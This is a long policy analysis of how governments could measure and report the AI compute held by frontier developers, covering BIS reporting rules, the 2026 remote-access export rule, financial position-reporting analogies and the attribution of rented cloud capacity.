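Companies would have emailed their notifications by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notification would have had to include activities planned for the six months after the deadline. Because the deadlines were three months apart, a cluster planned well in advance would first have appeared in a notification three to six months before the company acquired it. BIS would have had less warning if the company made its plans later.

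After the notification, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days from BIS's notice to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days, with a possible extension, to clarify anything BIS asked about. An exchange that used all three periods without an extension would have taken 51 days, plus the time BIS took to read and write.

BIS's questions had to cover training activities, who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), security measures, the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, and other safety and national-security matters. The executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster, but the proposed rule's list of mandatory topics mentioned neither. BIS could still have asked for them, because the list was not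 exhaustive.

Companies with no new activities would have had to confirm that to BIS in each of the seven quarters after their last notification.

#### The survey and the end of the proposal

Before it wrote the rule, BIS tried out the idea with a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by the time it published the proposal, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Companies that had answered the survey in full would have had to report only what had changed since. BIS had to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders can't judge how complete or consistent they were.

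AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarises a copy of the proposal dated November 2024, when it was still not final. Three days after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy. The proposal appears to have gone no further. The revocation ended the instruction to collect these reports, but the Defense Production Act remains in force, so the government still has the power to collect information from industry.

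### The monthly reports that began in November 2026

The United States now requires regular reports about some AI chips from suppliers rather than developers. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on illegally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there, but only if the supplier files monthly reports under section 743.10 of the export regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the exporter, reexporter or transferor as the party that reports, so a distributor that resells chips within Malaysia may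 also have to file.

Each report contains the following, as summarised by the National Law Review (2026):

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the detailed export classification
- the product name and stock code
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule's certificate, these reports include the quantity shipped. They also name ultimate parents, which should let officials connect a developer's subsidiaries. But every item describes a shipment, so the reports don't give the recipient's total.

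Suppose a US developer's data centre in Malaysia receives 2,000 B200s in December, 3,000 in January and 1,000 in February. An official who adds up the reports gets 6,000 B200s, or about 13,600 H100-equivalents. But the data centre already had 5,000 H100s before the rule took effect, and in February the developer moved 1,000 of the B200s to Japan. Its actual capacity in Malaysia is about 16,400 H100-equivalents. The reports cover shipments to and within the five countries, so neither the old chips nor the move to Japan would appear in them. The reports would also omit any chips the developer has in the United States, because chips that stay there aren't exports.

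The reports are due on the first business day of the month after each transaction, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A shipment on 30 November 2026 therefore had to be reported the next day, while one on 1 December didn't have to be reported until 4 January. This schedule is quick for export reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743* also requires an older set of reports on exports controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and on goods with military uses. Companies file those only twice a year, and they don't cover reexports.

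The exemption depends on the reports, so a supplier that ships chips and then fails to file may have made an unlicensed export. That risk gives the supplier a stronger reason to report than a $10,000 fine would.

The same rule does require one figure that resembles a balance. A supplier can avoid the licence requirement for a data centre that serves a Chinese company if the company uses the computing power only to recommend products or posts. To qualify, Katten explains, the supplier must give BIS the customer's name and the aggregate TPP provided to it. The figure covers one customer at the data centre and comes from a supplier seeking an exemption, so it is of little use for tracking developers in general.

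Governments that host the data centres may not see any of these reports. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament he had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, as quoted in The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysian officials wanted the names so they could monitor whether the equipment later left the country.

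Recent AI laws don't require developers to report regularly on how much compute they hold. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but not to report how many chips they have. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used in training, but they give that record to the EU's AI Office on request, and it covers past use. Separate EU energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report every year, including on their installed capacity, but those reports cover the data centres rather than the developers that use them.

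### Large traders and fund managers

Financial regulators have decades of experience with position reports. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) collects them daily for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects them quarterly from large investment managers on Form 13F.

| | CFTC large-trader reports | SEC Form 13F |
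|---|---|---|
| Who files | Brokers and clearing firms | The investment manager |
| Threshold | Set for each commodity, such as 250 contracts for corn | $100 million in listed US shares and similar securities |
| Reporting date | Every trading day | Last day of each quarter |
| Deadline | The next morning | 45 days after the quarter ends |
| How holdings are combined | By who owns or controls the accounts | By who makes the investment decisions |

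A trader can build a large futures position in a morning and close it within the week, so a quarterly report would not show it. Daily reports are practical because brokers already calculate every customer's position each day to decide how much collateral to demand. Once a customer reaches the threshold in any one delivery month, the broker reports all of that customer's positions in the commodity. The reports usually cover 70% to 90% of the outstanding contracts in a market.

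The brokers' role is the most worth copying. Each broker reports the balance a trader holds with it, and the CFTC adds these balances up using separate information it collects on who owns and controls each account. Cloud providers could likewise report how much capacity each customer had with them at the end of the month, which would give the regulator balances without relying on the developer. A trader can still stay below the reporting threshold by splitting its position among brokers, much as a chip buyer can split orders among sellers. For example, a trader with 240 corn contracts at each of four brokers has 960 in total but is below the threshold at every one. Also, every futures position passes through a clearing firm, but a developer can keep chips in its own building, where no comparable firm has a record of them.

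Form 13F is closer to what a developer would file. If a manager buys shares on 1 January, the public may not learn of them until 15 May, 134 days later. A new filer can take even longer, because the duty to file begins after the end of the calendar year. A manager that first passes $100 million in January doesn't have to file until the following February. A developer under the same terms could assemble a cluster, complete a 10^26 training run in 90 days and start another before its first report was due.

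Form 13F avoids counting the same shares twice. When two related managers share responsibility for shares, one reports them and the other files a notice naming the manager that did. Developers in a joint venture could do the same. The SEC also publishes a list of the securities the form covers, the equivalent of a conversion table for chips. The form leaves out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so it can make a manager look far more optimistic about a company than the manager is.

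In 2010 the SEC's inspector general found that nobody at the agency was regularly checking the forms for accuracy and completeness. The forms are public, so investors and journalists read them and sometimes notice mistakes. Reports on a developer's chips would probably be confidential, so nobody would check them unless the regulator did.

### What can happen between reporting dates

A developer could rent 32,500 H100s from 1 April to the end of 29 June, which is long enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run at 40% utilisation. Even if its reports had to include rented chips, those stating what it held on 31 March and 30 June would correctly omit these.

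More frequent reports make this harder:

| Reporting dates | Longest unseen rental in the example | H100s needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 90 days | 32,500 |
| Monthly | 29 days | 101,000 |
| Weekly | 6 days | 488,000 |

Moving from quarterly to monthly reports roughly triples the number of chips needed to hide the run. With 15 developers, it would also raise the number of filings from 60 a year to 180. That seems worthwhile if each filing contains only capacity figures, but not if each also includes the long list of safety questions in the 2024 proposal.

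A daily average would catch the rental without more filings. The developer had 32,500 H100s for 90 of the 91 days from 1 April to 30 June, so its average would be about 32,100. An average is a good guide to how much training was possible, because 101,000 chips for 29 days and 32,500 for 90 provide about the same number of chip-days. But it hides growth. A developer that grew steadily from zero to 100,000 chips during the quarter would average 50,000, so the regulator would need the closing figure as well. The developer would have to keep a daily record of its capacity, which is easy for rentals billed by the hour but more work for chips it owns in many places.

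Reporting the highest capacity on any day would show the largest cluster the developer could have assembled. But different developers' peaks can't be added together. If two developers rent the same 30,000 chips in different months, both will include them, and a national total will count them twice.

The developer can also time its transactions to lower the total it reports. If it reports what it holds on 31 March, it could sell 10,000 chips to a leasing company on 30 March and buy them back on 1 April, without unplugging any machines. Lehman Brothers did something similar with securities before it collapsed in 2008. Near the end of a quarter, it exchanged securities for cash, agreed to buy them back days later, and recorded the exchange as a sale. Its bankruptcy examiner found that this removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008.

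Reporting averages helps here too. After the 2008 crisis, regulators limited the total size of banks' holdings relative to their capital. European banks that calculated this ratio from quarter-end figures sharply cut some short-term lending at the end of each quarter. US banks, which had to use daily averages, made much smaller cuts.

A rule can also state that chips subject to a buyback agreement still belong to the seller. This would keep developers from using such agreements to lower their reported holdings, but officials would have to read contracts, and a developer could rely on an informal understanding instead.

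A simpler deterrent is to choose the reporting date after the period ends. On 1 July, the regulator could pick a random day from the past three months and ask each developer what it held that day. A developer that reduced its holdings only on 30 June would gain almost nothing. A 29-day rental would be harder to catch, since a single random date has a 32% chance of falling within it. Three independently chosen dates would raise that to about 68%. Developers would need the same daily records as for an average, and an honest developer might have to explain an unusual figure from a day when it was moving equipment.

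### Late reports and the meaning of "held"

A shorter deadline gets the figures to the regulator sooner but gives the developer less time to gather and correct records from its subsidiaries. One compromise is to require a provisional figure within five days and a final one within 45. The regulator would then handle two filings, and a developer could prepare the provisional one carelessly unless large corrections had consequences.

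Even an immediate report of current holdings gives no advance warning. The 2024 proposal called for developers to report their plans six months ahead, which is an advantage over both financial systems. Plans are less reliable than holdings, though, because deliveries slip, financing falls through, and a company can truthfully report that it hasn't yet decided. The regulator should therefore keep plans out of its total and ask what happened to each one. Plans are also among a developer's most valuable commercial secrets, so a leak would do more damage than a leak of last quarter's holdings.

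The regulator can avoid much of the argument over what "held" means by asking for separate figures. The developer with 52,000 H100-equivalents would report its running, crated, broken and leased chips on four lines, and the regulator would decide which to add. A fifth line could show its affiliates' chips and its stake in each affiliate. The form would take longer to complete, and the developer could still put chips on the wrong line. For example, if it reported 8,000 chips as under repair, it might be honestly counting a bad batch or keeping working chips out of the total.

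Only someone who inspects the chips can settle that. An auditor could visit a sample of sites without notice, compare serial numbers with the developer's list and check whether the machines reported as broken are running. This is feasible for 15 companies but expensive, because each may have data centres in several countries and some will be in buildings owned by someone else. The auditor also starts from the developer's own list of sites, and would need another source to find a data centre missing from it.

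## How rented cloud capacity complicates each method

Nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to other companies, which complicates both methods. A flag on a cloud contract may come years before the chips are running. A periodic report of the chips each company owns would leave out both developers, though they are among the world's largest users of AI chips.

### Forms of rental

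| Form | When the developer can use the chips | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand hours | Within minutes, if the provider has chips free | A usage log and a monthly bill |
| Reserved capacity | From the start date in the contract | A contract with the number of chips and the dates |
| Multi-year commitment with staged delivery | In batches, often over several years | A contract, then a delivery record for each batch |
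| Whole data centre for one tenant | As the provider finishes each building, or at once if the site is already running | A lease, plus the owner's construction and chip purchases |

On-demand contracts set prices rather than quantities, so only the provider's log shows how many chips a customer had on a given day. Reserved capacity is often take-or-pay, meaning the customer has to pay whether or not it runs the chips. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies buying AI businesses, also describes minimum-spend contracts, which can commit a developer to a sum without specifying which chips it will buy. The guide warns buyers that a developer may have secured capacity through letters of intent, reservations or off-balance-sheet financing that don't appear on its list of material contracts. A reporting rule that covered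 only signed contracts could miss the same deals.

Staged delivery can be slow. In 2025 Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. The contract runs to the end of 2031 and averages about $2.3 billion a year. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, infers from CoreWeave's accounts that in early 2026 Meta was spending at an annual rate of at most $800 million, about a third of the contract's average.

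Amazon built its Project Rainier campus in Indiana for one tenant. Epoch AI estimates that the site held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic is the only user or by far the main one. Colossus 1, by contrast, was already running when Anthropic rented it in May 2026. About 280,000 H100-equivalents passed from one developer to another without anybody buying or shipping a chip, so a flag on chip sales would have missed the transfer.

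### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (millions) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
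| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The developer itself, now part of SpaceX |

Epoch AI compares chips only by their 8-bit speed, so its H100-equivalents can differ from those based on TPP. It counts a B300 as about 2.5 H100s, compared with 3.4 under TPP.

OpenAI has disclosed its capacity only as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI also signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

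Anthropic's contracts are better documented because it filed a prospectus for a share listing in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* lists four of its commitments:

| Provider | Commitment | Runs until |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Google Cloud | $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion | April 2036 |
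| Microsoft Azure | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

The SpaceX end date comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The prospectus omits how many gigawatts Anthropic has and how its capacity divides among chip types, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports. A regulator therefore couldn't work out Anthropic's capacity from the 335-page prospectus.

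Even when a developer owns its chips, the regulator has to know who else is renting them. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, used to be simpler to track. Before SpaceX acquired it, it was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025, an inventory of the two Colossus sites would have found about nine-tenths of its capacity. By mid-2026 the sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but Anthropic was renting at least 280,000 of them. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, probably another 280,000 H100-equivalents, from October.

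### Converting a contract into chips

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years, securing up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. Nearly 1 gigawatt would come online by the end of 2026. To turn that into a number of chips, someone has to fill in what the announcement leaves out. The middle estimate below assumes that:

- the capacity reaches 1 gigawatt at the end of 2026 and grows by 1 gigawatt a year to 5 at the end of 2030
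- the gigawatts measure the power of the computing equipment, without cooling
- every chip is a Trainium2, drawing 871 watts including its share of the server and network, which is Epoch AI's estimate
- each chip is worth 0.66 of an H100, from the ratio of their 8-bit speeds

One gigawatt then supports about 1.15 million chips, or 750,000 H100-equivalents.

The low estimate assumes that only half the planned capacity has arrived at each date, and that the gigawatts include cooling and other overheads, which add 40% to the equipment's power. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 70% for these overheads. The high estimate keeps the middle schedule but assumes that half of the 2026 chips, and all later ones, are twice as fast for the same power. The 50% shortfall and the doubling of speed are invented figures.

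| Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 0.41 million chips (0.27 million H100-equivalents) | 1.15 million (0.75 million) | 1.15 million (1.13 million) |
| End of 2028 | 1.23 million (0.81 million) | 3.44 million (2.26 million) | 3.44 million (4.15 million) |
| End of 2030 | 2.05 million (1.35 million) | 5.74 million (3.77 million) | 5.74 million (7.16 million) |

The high estimate is about four times the low one at the end of 2026 and more than five times at the end of 2030. The wording of the announcement could widen the gap further. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which would draw about 0.87 gigawatts. If "nearly 1GW total" included those chips, the new capacity in 2026 would be only about 0.1 gigawatts. The more natural reading is that all of the announced capacity is new, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on an interpretation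 of the wording.

Dollars are a worse measure of compute. The $100 billion averages $10 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid about $1.34 per H100-equivalent per hour on its long contracts in 2025, and at that price $10 billion rents 850,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Google's deal with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per hour, at which $10 billion would rent 250,000. Even at the lower price, the middle estimate's 5 gigawatts would cost $44 billion a year, so $100 billion would pay for little more than two years. Amazon's own chips may be much cheaper than Nvidia's, and "up to 5 gigawatts" may include capacity that Anthropic never takes, but the announcement doesn't give enough detail to tell.

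The headline totals for all of Anthropic's deals have also moved around a great deal:

- The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave its total in September 2026, and ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) reports that those deals covered 14.8 gigawatts.
- The October prospectus put future commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News.
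- The news site MarketWatch calculated up to $807 billion of potential spending on the day of the filing, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes.
- An updated prospectus gave $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

These figures cover different periods and different kinds of commitment, so the increase doesn't show how many chips Anthropic added. Its actual bill for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion.

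Recent cloud bills are a better guide to a developer's compute than contract values, because a developer mostly pays for capacity it already has. From OpenAI's reported cloud spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company had 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million it estimates from power capacity. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives about 30% more than the power method. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, yet an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

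### What happens to transaction flags

In the same month as the Amazon deal, Anthropic (2026) signed for "multiple gigawatts" of Google's TPUs, with the first due in 2027. heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* reports that Broadcom, which helps make those chips, put its part at 3.5 gigawatts in a US securities filing. A regulator that added both contracts to Anthropic's running total at signature would have recorded up to 8.5 gigawatts of new capacity in April 2026, when hardly any of it was running. The total is six times what OpenAI's memo estimated Anthropic had a few months earlier.

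Counting rented capacity only on delivery would lose the advance warning, so the regulator should keep two totals, one for capacity in service and one for capacity on order. The provider would file the contract with its delivery schedule, then send a brief notice as each batch becomes available. The regulator shouldn't move chips between the totals automatically on the planned date, because schedules slip. In early 2025, after cloud companies had received Nvidia's GB200 servers, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations by months.

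The on-order total would be more reliable than the six-month plans in the 2024 US proposal, since a developer that changes its mind may still have to pay. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported in September 2026 that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The total would also give a longer warning, since it would include reservations like those UA.News describes, for capacity that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031.

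When a customer signs a minimum-spend contract, the cloud provider may not know how many chips the customer will use or which type. The provider could report the dollar commitment at signing and the chips once the customer chooses them, as long as the regulator doesn't convert the dollar figure into a chip count in the meantime.

Thresholds for each cloud provider have the same weakness as thresholds for each chip seller, because a developer can exceed the threshold in total without exceeding it at any one company. Suppose a rule requires a notice when one customer passes 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses together supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 at the end of 2025. Amazon also rented Anthropic chips elsewhere, but the amount it supplied could easily have been below the threshold even though Anthropic's total was an estimated 1.19 million. The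 amount Google supplied was probably further below the threshold.

### What happens to position reports

If each company had been required to report only the chips it owned, OpenAI and Anthropic would have reported almost none at the end of 2025, although they were using an estimated 2.9 million H100-equivalents between them. Google would have reported about 5 million H100-equivalents, three times what Epoch AI estimates Google's AI lab was using.

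If owners and tenants both report, the regulator counts rented chips twice. For mid-2026, SpaceX would report the 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the Colossus sites and Anthropic would report the 280,000 of them in Colossus 1, giving a total of 1.68 million when the sites hold only 1.4 million. Leases can add a third party. UA.News reports that banks and investors are financing a new company to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Under its "Anthropic Direct" strategy, Anthropic leases computing equipment while other firms supply the property and power and run the data centres. The leasing company, the operator and Anthropic could each have a plausible reason to report the same machines.

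Separate lines for chips owned, rented out and rented in prevent this:

usable capacity = owned + rented in − rented out

| Colossus sites, mid-2026 (H100-equivalents) | Owned | Rented in | Rented out | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,400,000 | 0 | 280,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 280,000 | 0 | 280,000 |
| Total | 1,400,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 | 1,400,000 |

The table ignores any part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic was renting. The usable column now adds up to the number of chips that exist. For this to work in practice, each party has to name the other and both have to use the same start date. If SpaceX removes the chips from its report when the contract starts and Anthropic adds them only after testing, the chips will be missing from both reports for a while. The data-centre operator would list chips under "owned" only if it owned them. Capacity on order also needs a separate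 line.

### What providers can check, and when to doubt them

Renting also gives regulators an advantage. Egan and Heim point out that a government can't easily recall chips after a company has bought them, but a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time. Heim and colleagues would use that power for enforcement. They also propose that providers secure models against theft, keep records of compute use and verify what customers claim about their work. They would extend the record-keeping to American customers training frontier models, as well as foreign ones.

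Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could probably tell whether a large job is training a model or running a finished one without reading the customer's code or data. But a customer may try to disguise training as something else, and they list detecting training despite such evasion among the unsolved problems. Without direct access to a customer's code and data, providers can't currently verify which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. "Confidential computing", which protects data while a chip is processing it, might eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

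Accumulated capacity is much easier to verify, since the provider needs to confirm only the type and number of chips and the dates.

A cloud provider might not report honestly if it has a financial stake in the customer. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before the April deal, in which it invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. Google is also an investor. Both companies, along with Microsoft, sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If a provider's report led a regulator to restrict such a customer, the provider could lose rental income and its shares in the customer could lose value. It might report the number of chips truthfully but could still choose the narrowest reading of an ambiguous rule.

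Billing limits how much rented capacity a cloud provider can hide. To hide 50,000 rented chips, the provider would have to hide the income from them or explain to its auditors what the customer was paying for. Regulators could therefore ask providers to base their reports on the same records as their invoices.

That safeguard doesn't work when the provider and the developer are the same firm. Google DeepMind may have no rental contract with Google and no invoice for an outside auditor to check. Heim and colleagues say a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer, but someone would still have to decide which internal work counts. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab uses between a third and four-fifths of Meta's operating AI chips. The range is wide because Meta also uses the chips to choose posts and advertisements. Meta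 could also move chips from advertising to model training without a transaction.

For these firms, it makes sense to count every AI chip the company has not rented to outsiders, whatever the chip is being used for at the time. This overstates what the AI lab normally gets, but it is closer to what the company could assemble for a large training run. The company could report how it divides the chips internally on a separate line.

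### Whose total the chips belong in

Suppose a provider owns 100,000 H100s. Developer A reserves 60,000 but keeps only 45,000 busy on average. Developer B rents 30,000 on demand for eight hours a day, and the provider runs its own models on the remaining 10,000. Three attribution rules give very different totals:

| Rule | Provider | Developer A | Developer B | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
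| Contract holder (reserved chips only) | 40,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| User, in proportion to chip-hours | 10,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 |

Attributing compute to the owner of the chips is easiest to check against the physical hardware, and it counts each chip exactly once. It is useful for a national inventory but almost no help in finding out what developers can do.

The contract-holder rule gives the right answer for A, which could start using all 60,000 chips tomorrow. It misses B, which has no reservation. It also attributes capacity only to whoever signed the contract, even if that company passes the capacity on to somebody else.

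Chip-hours divide shared capacity fairly and come directly from the bills. But they measure use rather than capacity, so they understate A's capacity by a quarter and B's capacity during its eight hours by two-thirds. They are also available only after the chips have been used, and a developer that stockpiled chips without running them would appear to have none.

The best way to measure accumulated capacity is probably to attribute reserved chips to the contract holder, on-demand chips to the customer at its highest use in the period, and the rest to the owner. Customers can reach their peaks at different times, so adding up their figures could count the same chip more than once, and the regulator would need the owners' figures for any national total. The same form could include chip-hours as a record of use.

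Chips that run a developer's models on a cloud provider's own service are harder to assign to one company. Amazon sells access to Claude this way, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales, while OpenAI historically did not pay for Microsoft's. A rule that assigned chips to whoever pays for them would therefore count these chips in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's, although they do the same job. The difference could be large, since the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. A regulator concerned with training could instead ask who can switch the chips to other work, and count them in the cloud provider's total if only the provider can.

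## Resellers, affiliates and other intermediaries

A regulator can correctly assign chips to the contract holder only if that company uses them. Often a developer is two or three contracts away from the chips' owner, and each company in the chain knows only its own supplier and customer. The companies in between are intermediaries, and the organisation that finally uses the chips is the ultimate user. A look-through rule assigns capacity to the ultimate user or its ultimate parent, regardless of who holds the contract.

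### Whose name is in the records

| Intermediary | Buyer in the chip seller's records | Supplier in the developer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller of cloud capacity | The cloud provider that owns the chips | The reseller |
| Specialist GPU cloud that rents to a larger cloud | The specialist cloud | The larger cloud |
| Leasing or special-purpose company | The leasing company | The leasing company or the data-centre operator |
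| Subsidiary | The subsidiary | None, if the developer reports the chips as its own |
| Joint venture | The joint venture | The joint venture, or none |

The chip seller's records don't name the developer in any of these cases, unless a subsidiary happens to share its name.

A reseller buys cloud capacity in bulk and resells it in smaller amounts. Suppose one reserves 3,000 H100s and divides them equally among three developers. The cloud provider would report a single customer with 3,000 chips. If the reporting rule covers only companies that own chips, the reseller doesn't have to file, and none of the three developers appears in any notice. Each developer could name the reseller in its own report but may not know which cloud provider supplies the chips.

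A specialist cloud's customer records can be accurate and still not show all the capacity a developer uses, because some of it may be sold through another cloud. Reuters reported in June 2025 that CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google, which would sell it to OpenAI. CoreWeave also had direct contracts with OpenAI. CoreWeave would therefore list part of OpenAI's capacity under OpenAI and part under Google, while OpenAI would list the second part as coming from Google. A regulator that compared only CoreWeave's figure for OpenAI with OpenAI's figure for CoreWeave would find that they matched, and would miss the capacity sold through Google. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and CoreWeave's invoices alone wouldn't show how much of that capacity Microsoft used itself.

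A special-purpose company exists to hold one set of assets, usually so that lenders can claim them if a loan isn't repaid. CoreWeave has borrowed against its chips through subsidiaries with names such as CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV, which an official could easily trace to CoreWeave. But a leasing company owned by outside investors, like the one planned to buy Broadcom chips for Anthropic, may share no owner, address or part of its name with the developer, in which case the lease is the only document that connects them.

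Subsidiaries are simpler because the developer controls them and can list them. A joint venture may have no majority owner, so a rule that assigns chips to the majority owner would leave the venture's chips unassigned.

### The US rule on remote access

The United States now has a detailed look-through rule for computing power, but it applies only to customers connected with certain countries. "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026, before the government had considered public comments. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

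Those restrictions applied to hardware. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips therefore seemed able to rent them abroad.

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that it knows gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the equivalent of 758 H100s. The same applies to anyone who later re-exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, so the Singapore subsidiary of a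 Shanghai company is restricted. The rule has no exception for overseas data centres that American companies run, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

An operator can't stay below the threshold by putting 600 H100s in each of two linked data centres. Data centres are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Cloud companies connect most of their sites to some extent, so they will have to decide how much connection makes sites linked. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

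The access must be "to or for" a restricted company. BIS says this includes access for an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a locally owned start-up in Singapore. If the start-up uses them to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the data centre is providing access "for" the Shenzhen company, even if that company never logs in to the machines.

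Providing models is the broadest of the three. A developer might sell the same finished model to hundreds of companies, one of them Chinese. It is unclear whether the operator should then count the chips that trained the model, the chips that answer the Chinese customer's queries, or the developer's whole rental. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may have to amend their contracts to find out what their customers do for others, and that those customers may have to amend their own.

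#### The seller's duty to ask

A chip seller can't see who logs in to a data centre. Under the rule, the seller is therefore expected to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. BIS included ownership so that companies couldn't avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in the National Law Review).

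If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the doubt before it ships the chips. This sensibly reverses the usual incentive, because a seller could otherwise ask no questions and then claim that it knew nothing.

The presumption is less useful against a data centre that gives incomplete answers. For example, it might truthfully state that its largest customer is a Singapore reseller with Singapore owners. The reseller would pass the ownership check, and the seller would still not know who was using the chips. Katten says "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the licence requirement. It recommends that data centres' contracts prohibit resale to restricted companies and allow the data centre to audit customers, suspend them or end their contracts.

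#### Later changes and existing customers

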